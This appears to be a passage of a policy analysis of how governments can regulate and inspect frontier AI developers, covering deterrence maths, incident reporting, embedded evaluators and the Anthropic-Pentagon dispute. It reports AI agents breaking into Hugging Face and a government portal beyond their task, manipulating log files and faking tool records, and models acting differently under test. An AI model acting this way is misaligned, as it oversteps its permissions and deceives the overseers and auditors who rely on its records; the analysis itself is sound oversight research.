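The payoff table shows why a developer might, out of self-interest, ask the government for a binding rule that it would not adopt alone. Without a penalty, both firms cut corners and earn $200 million. If each knew that the other faced an expected penalty of $200 million for cutting corners, both would comply, pay no penalty and earn $300 million.

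Both leading developers have asked for such rules. In June Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In October Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, 2026). Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

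OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that month that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness and that companies should not wait for legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes shared safety standards, but Tech Trenches notes that it includes no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

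It is easy for a company to support a rule before its text is written. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, and it was narrower than the company's public proposals. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A developer could take many smaller risks without reaching that threshold. The companies' public statements are therefore decent evidence that they see the race as a problem, but they don't show how a company would behave if a strict rule delayed its own best model.

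### Has a standard ever stopped a release?

The clearest evidence that a standard binds would be a regulator delaying a release against the developer's wishes, under a rule the developer knew beforehand. A voluntary pause, however expensive, doesn't show that a standard binds, because the company could have chosen otherwise.

The removal of Claude Fable 5 in June comes close. Anthropic plainly did not want to stop. An official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* reports that officials then gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models.

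The order was not based on a rule. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the Commerce Department, which issued the order, had tested and approved Fable days before its release. The order did not cover OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable abilities. Anthropic was already feuding with the administration over military uses of its models. Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* reports that one pro-regulation group warned against "political favoritism".

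This matters for deterrence as well as fairness. A penalty encourages compliance only if it falls more often on firms that break the rule. If a firm that complies still has a chance *q* of suffering the same loss, the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *G*

In the first example, with a $600 million penalty and a $150 million gain, a 10 per cent chance of punishing a compliant firm would raise the required detection rate from 25 to 35 per cent. If regulators punished compliant and careless firms equally often, no penalty, however large, would give firms a reason to comply. The order against Fable probably made developers fear the US government, but they may not have learned from it which tests to run.

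Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its best models, so the threat of a severe sanction may have made this milder request effective. But the request again covered only one model, and there was no published standard for the next developer to follow.

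Europe has better examples, though they concern privacy. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. That June Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Bard, because the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google made changes and launched Bard there a month later.

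In both cases a regulator used a general law already in force to bind a company, which changed its product so that it could launch it or keep it on the market. As of early December 2026, there is no comparable case on the public record for frontier safety. The Commission could produce one, since it can restrict a model's access to the European market and is already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The Florida court could too, because the state is asking it to forbid new OpenAI models without additional safeguards.

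In the privacy cases, OpenAI and Google needed only a few weeks to satisfy the regulators, so resisting would have gained them little. A developer facing six months of retraining, with a rival ready to release, would have far more reason to fight the order or to hide the problem that led to it.

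## Can the state see what it regulates?

A fine deters a developer only if somebody is likely to discover the violation, and officials have learned most of what they know about frontier models from the firms that build them. These firms know more about their systems and conduct than the regulator does, which economists call an information asymmetry.

Officials may not know what a model can do, how the firm behaves, or which unreleased models the firm has. A measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. For example, a government laboratory could test a released chatbot thoroughly and still know nothing about a stronger model that the company's engineers had been using for months.

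### Hidden abilities, hidden conduct and hidden models

Ignorance of what a model can do leads to adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 with the example of used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them and the market fills with bad ones. Similarly, if customers cannot see which AI developer properly tested whether its model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen, the developer that paid for the tests cannot charge more to cover them, and one that skipped them can undercut it.

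Voluntary testing can make a government too optimistic about the whole industry, because the developers with the least to hide are the most willing to submit their models. But if everyone knows that a trustworthy test is available, refusing it looks suspicious, so a developer with a fairly safe model has a reason to take it. This pressure works only when outsiders notice a refusal, which they may not if a developer submits one model and keeps quiet about another.

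The state's ignorance of how a firm behaves creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the loss and nobody is watching. Insured drivers, for example, may leave their cars unlocked because the insurer will pay for a theft. Similarly, a developer might promise in its safety framework to monitor its agents, then switch the monitoring off to save computing power. Testing the model would not reveal this, because the model is the same either way.

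Neither idea quite covers a model that officials don't know exists, because they can't ask what it can do or how staff handle it. Such models are already a practical concern. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and developers use unreleased models to build the next ones. California requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but developers write these summaries themselves.

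### Three models out of twenty

Suppose a developer has 20 internal models, one of which has a dangerous flaw, and an inspector has time to examine three. If the inspector draws them at random, the chance of including the flawed model is

3 ÷ 20 = 15%

If the examination catches the flaw only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to 7.5 per cent. Four visits a year, each with a new random draw, would raise the chance of examining the flawed model at least once to 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 per cent.

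These figures are low for deterrence, which required at least a 25 per cent chance of detection in the earlier example of a $600 million fine. To reach that in one visit, the inspector would have to examine five of the 20 models and catch every flaw in them.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses the models. If the developer picks the three, the chance of including the flawed one may be zero, and the inspector may leave more confident than before. Random selection also fails if the developer lists only 19 models and leaves out the flawed one. So the inspector first needs a complete list. New York's new disclosure statement will not provide one, because developers need not name any models in it.

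A sensible inspector would start with the largest models, models with internet access, and any that employees had complained about, then choose the rest at random so that the developer could not predict which.

### What the firms knew, and when

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company had known for between 10 and 40 days by then.

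A legal duty to report would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI discovered the incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the law probably would not have covered this one anyway, since nobody was hurt. To discover it sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its own agents better.

The company also took a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in, as ten members of the House of Representatives complained in a letter described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. They cited an independent review that found the agents had manipulated log files and faked records of the tools they used. Auditors rely on a firm's records, so agents that falsify them can mislead auditors even when the firm's managers are honest.

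There may be many more such cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation, but the suit may reveal more than the AI laws have so far, because a plaintiff can demand internal documents and question staff under oath.

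Even a cooperative firm may not know what its model can do. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. METR says its current tasks cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours, so it cannot properly measure the models that work alone for longest. Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Disclosure laws can help the state learn what a firm already knows, but finding out what neither of them knows requires better tests.

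### Governments that test

Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test frontier AI models. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it tests unreleased ones only when a developer agrees.

The American body, CAISI, also depends on agreement. It tests models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Its footing is weaker than AISI's. Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, but has never formally authorised the body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years.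 By comparison, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluating AI over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

Small public teams have still found things that firms missed or had not disclosed. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says OpenAI was among the first developers to sign voluntary agreements with both bodies. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

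Anyone can download the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without permission. It reported in September 2025 that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. DeepSeek had not published such a figure. Officials can therefore learn a good deal about what a model can do once they have it, but they can't learn much this way about the firm's conduct or about models that nobody has shown them.

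President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was meant to involve officials earlier. It told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

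The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers three days has broken no rule. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. Because the access period is tied to a planned release, a developer has no deadline for showing officials a model it means to keep for its own engineers.

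The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make the review compulsory. Congress has not passed it. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its initial release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

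This would largely remove the adverse selection in voluntary testing, because developers with something to hide could no longer stay away. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances, and he is probably right about clearances. But if the government fails to finish a review in time, the developer may deploy anyway. That rule protects firms from government inaction, but it would also let models through unreviewed if the NSA were overworked. Much would also depend on what counts as a substantial modification, because developers update their models often. A review tied to release might have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

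### How the FAA lost sight of a design change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much more power over Boeing than any of these bodies has over an AI developer. It could refuse to certify an aircraft and had decades of experience, yet it approved the 737 MAX when key staff did not know how one of the plane's flight-control systems worked.

About 1,500 Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised them. Congress had encouraged this delegation for years because the agency could not hire enough engineers to inspect everything itself.

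The system was called MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. MCAS pushed it back down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design it worked only at high speed, needed readings from two different kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped one of the two readings and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so a single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

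The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had found in October 2019 that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups, so nobody there could easily see what the whole system did. Boeing had also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

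Boeing had withheld information as well. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. (A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.)

The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 is more worrying for anyone who wants private staff to act for a regulator. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

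After a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019. Better information alone would not have been enough, because the FAA also had to be willing to ground the planes.

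The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and activates only once each time they show a problem, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots. In December 2020 Congress changed the rules for delegation. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's command. The law also requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, forbids managers to interfere with those employees, and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

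These changes helped but did not solve the problem. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The next month an expert review required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's new structure had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against the FAA's delegates.

The parallel with AI is closest when a product changes after review. The FAA's staff had studied one version of MCAS, but Boeing built a different one. Similarly, an AI developer might change a model's safeguards after outside testing ends. Any AI law would benefit from a rule requiring developers to report such changes to one official who sees the whole system.

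### Which remedy closes which gap

| Remedy | What a model can do | How the firm behaves | Which models exist | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | Yes | Hardly at all | Only those nearing release | Risks from internal use |
| Incident reporting | Partly, after the event | Partly | Only if one is involved in an incident | Events that the firm hasn't noticed or the law doesn't cover |
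| Whistleblower protection | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Problems that no employee knows about or dares to report |
| Audits with deep access | If the auditor also tests models | Yes, for the period examined | If the auditor gets a full list | Changes made after the audit |
| Evaluators inside the firm | Yes | Yes, as it happens | Yes, unless the firm selects the models | Anything outside the agreed access |

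Incident reporting is the cheapest of these, and support for it is growing. Lau and colleagues report that a group of business leaders has called for compulsory reporting, and that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose incidents once Democrats take over Congress. A new cross-party House caucus also intends to assess the causes of incidents and inform Congress's response. A better law would cover both serious near misses and intrusions that do little damage, like the Australian one.

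Whistleblowers can reveal what no test would find, including models missing from the official list. California's law protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention outside evaluators.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

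Auditors with deep access to a company can answer questions that public documents can't. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. On 5 November 2026 METR published a larger study based on Anthropic's data and staff interviews. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The pace of development directly affects how much time regulators have, and no test of a released model could have revealed it.

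Readers of such a study still have to take a lot on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it.

Auditors can also have too much to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days in total on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six days is very little time to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did, even with full access to the records.

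### From pledge to pilot

Evaluators who work inside a firm have more time to examine a model and can follow it through training. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said Anthropic would do so, giving them desks, badges and laptops (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI.

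Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

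Anthropic has since come fairly close to its pledge with one evaluator. On 15 October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

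Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. As it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls.
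- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- **Transluce**, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, will spend six weeks checking how well the company's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

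Apollo and Transluce will see "selected" models, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is the same inspection problem as when a firm chooses which three of its 20 models to show. thezvi welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors, but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The pilots therefore leave the moral hazard in the firm's conduct largely unaddressed.

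Contact with staff is also restricted. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Engineers are unlikely to report awkward information this way. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

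OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also secured the useful right to tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions, so the public will at least learn roughly where the gaps are.

One danger of more access is that evaluators who share an office with a developer's engineers for years could easily come to defer to the developer. American bank regulators have long kept examiners permanently inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often deferred to the banks they were supposed to challenge. Rotating evaluators would help, as would a rule against taking a job with the developer soon after their posting.

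A law could also deal with the redactions. McCandlish's argument about handing out a roadmap is a fair reason to keep some details from the public and rival developers, but it is weak when applied to a regulator whose staff must protect trade secrets. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers' reports on the largest developers would go to the government and the firm at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their present terms voluntarily, and no law stops them from narrowing access when the current agreements end.

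## Does the concentration of capability put firms beyond the state's reach?

Anthropic and OpenAI can set the terms on which outsiders inspect them partly because so few firms build comparable models. A government that dislikes those terms will struggle to find another frontier model to study, or other people who know how to study one. If it depends on these firms heavily enough, it may not dare to use its legal powers over them.

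### Five developers and one small agency

Khan (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The number depends on how "frontier" is defined. Kim (2026), in *Nobody's Blueprint*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2024. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so industry's share of the most capable models is probably higher.

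One developer can raise far more money at once than CAISI would receive in a year. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That would fund CAISI for about 800 years at the $100 million a year proposed in the Great American AI Act draft. The comparison is imperfect because a share sale is not an annual budget.

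Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies also held about 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI, which opened fully that year, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, while xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 200,000. A testing body doesn't need to match Colossus, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Khan expects CAISI to have more trouble paying for staff than for computing power.

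Most of those people work for the developers. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that almost 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Khan thinks that a credible public tester will have to hire from the frontier firms, since hardly anyone else has the experience, and that some staff will inevitably return to those firms. She therefore wants cooling-off periods and rules that keep staff out of decisions about their former employers.

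Kim argues that the state's absence from the early work matters more than the size of the firms. The Defense Department funded the network that became the internet, and federal agencies helped define its protocols, so officials understood the technology before companies entered the field. With AI, private firms built the foundations first. Kim does not conclude that governments must therefore build their own systems, and she points to genetically modified crops, where governments set the conditions for entering the food supply without running rival breeding programmes.

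The crop example fits Europe better than the United States. The European Union requires approval before anyone sells a genetically modified crop as food, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration has relied on voluntary consultation since 1992. Europe's power comes from its ability to refuse a product, as regulators can with aircraft and medicines.

### Who writes the tests?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates. People usually associate it with lobbyists and promises of jobs, but it can also occur because only the regulated firms know how to write the rules.

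OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, states that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules. Under the blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI could not block the release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

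Khan objects mainly to the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers, among others, on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, using measurements that the developers supply. There is no agreed measure yet, so whoever defines one will largely determine which models count as dangerous. Khan warns that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime".

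If the agreed benchmark counts only research projects that a model finishes without help, a model that does nine-tenths of the work on every project would score zero. Congress could set a strict limit on the score, and every developer would still comply even as AI took over most of their research.

Khan accepts that CAISI needs the firms' expertise. She would have it publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them, and keep the final say over the text. These conditions are sensible, but few independent experts have seen how a frontier developer uses its models internally.

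If Congress overrides the state laws before CAISI has working tests, developers could spend years subject to neither. Khan cites the precedent of a 2022 law that required critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents they must report. She also suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission.

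The bills introduced since June suggest that OpenAI has influenced the debate without controlling it, though legislators may have reached some of the same conclusions on their own. The American AI Security Act, like OpenAI's blueprint, would let developers deploy if the government's review runs late. But the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to stop a model, which OpenAI's blueprint leaves out. Developers also disagree with each other. Khan reports that eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Legislators can use such disagreements to question what any one company tells them is feasible.

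Firms will probably have the most influence over the tests for recursive self-improvement, because the evidence comes from their own laboratories. They have less of an advantage with nuclear weapons or hacking, where government agencies have their own secrets and specialists.

### The customer that wanted fewer limits

A government may hesitate to punish a company whose products its armed forces use. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best test of this so far.

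The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the background in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

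On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing any business with it.

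Hegseth then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She held that the department could choose another supplier, but that the broader measures were "illegal and baseless". The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the department had installed it.

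The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case before it depended on a 2018 procurement law that covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail during an operation. They cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

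The refusals are rather weak evidence. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, according to the California order. The statement about a possible operation is more serious, because a commander cannot stop to argue with a supplier about its terms.

The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive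 in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute suggests that the state can act against a supplier it relies on, though not easily. The department gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, and CNBC reported that the armed forces used the model in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what makes such a move expensive, including rewriting applications, transferring data and retraining staff. But by 20 November Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said it no longer used Claude for war activities. The department could do without Anthropic because competitors wanted the work. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department on the night the deadline expired. If all five developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth would have had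 much less leverage.

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. It still kept its restrictions, and in November investors bought its shares in what Adevărul describes as the largest listing ever. A government that refuses to buy from a leading developer can therefore hurt the company without making it give in.

The department used its power as a customer to remove limits on AI, while other officials in the same government were asking developers for stronger ones. This is worrying for safety standards because developers now know that being cautious can lose them federal business.

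In the department's defence, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty. Anyone who wants elected governments to do the steering should find this fairly persuasive. Anthropic replied that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving it to the company's terms or the secretary's deadline.

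### Paying for influence and threatening to leave

AI companies and their backers spend heavily on American politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Spending on federal lobbying varies widely between firms. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million and OpenAI less than $2 million.

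The election spending did not produce a Congress that wants to leave AI alone. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Many winning candidates for state office had promised to act on data centres or digital surveillance. But spending may affect the details of bills more than the results of elections, and legislators in California and New York had already weakened several provisions before passing their laws.

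Private access to officials may work better. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, so the transfer may have been routine. The chip decision is stronger evidence because the policy changed in Nvidia's favour.

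Firms have achieved less by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next models that handled both images and text in the EU, because it considered the rules unpredictable. Outside frontier AI, Meta has blocked news on its platforms in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying publishers, and both Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU in 2025 as new transparency rules took effect.

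In each of these withdrawals, the company gave up one product or feature but stayed in the market. No leading American developer is known to have pulled all its models out of the EU because of the AI Act, and most signed the Code of Practice. A small country has more reason to take the threat of withdrawal seriously, since a developer loses little by leaving it.

### What a government can still withhold

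Concentration also makes some of a regulator's work easier. Khan points out that governments usually certify private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check. With about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself. A budget of $100 million a year would give it $20 million for each developer, enough for a serious permanent team. Khan concedes that the work would grow as developers produce more versions and internal models. But inspectors would not have to search through thousands of small firms to find a hidden one, as regulators of security guards do.

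The few firms that build frontier models also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. The controls have probably slowed some Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

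Enforcement has been patchy. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Commerce addressed this loophole only on 16 November, with an interim rule, and a week later added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies. Members of Congress want to write tighter controls into the annual defence bill.

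These measures all target foreign buyers. The US government has not yet made American developers' supply of chips depend on how well they test their models. It could, but Trump may not want to, having just helped Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, get his job back. Huang resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

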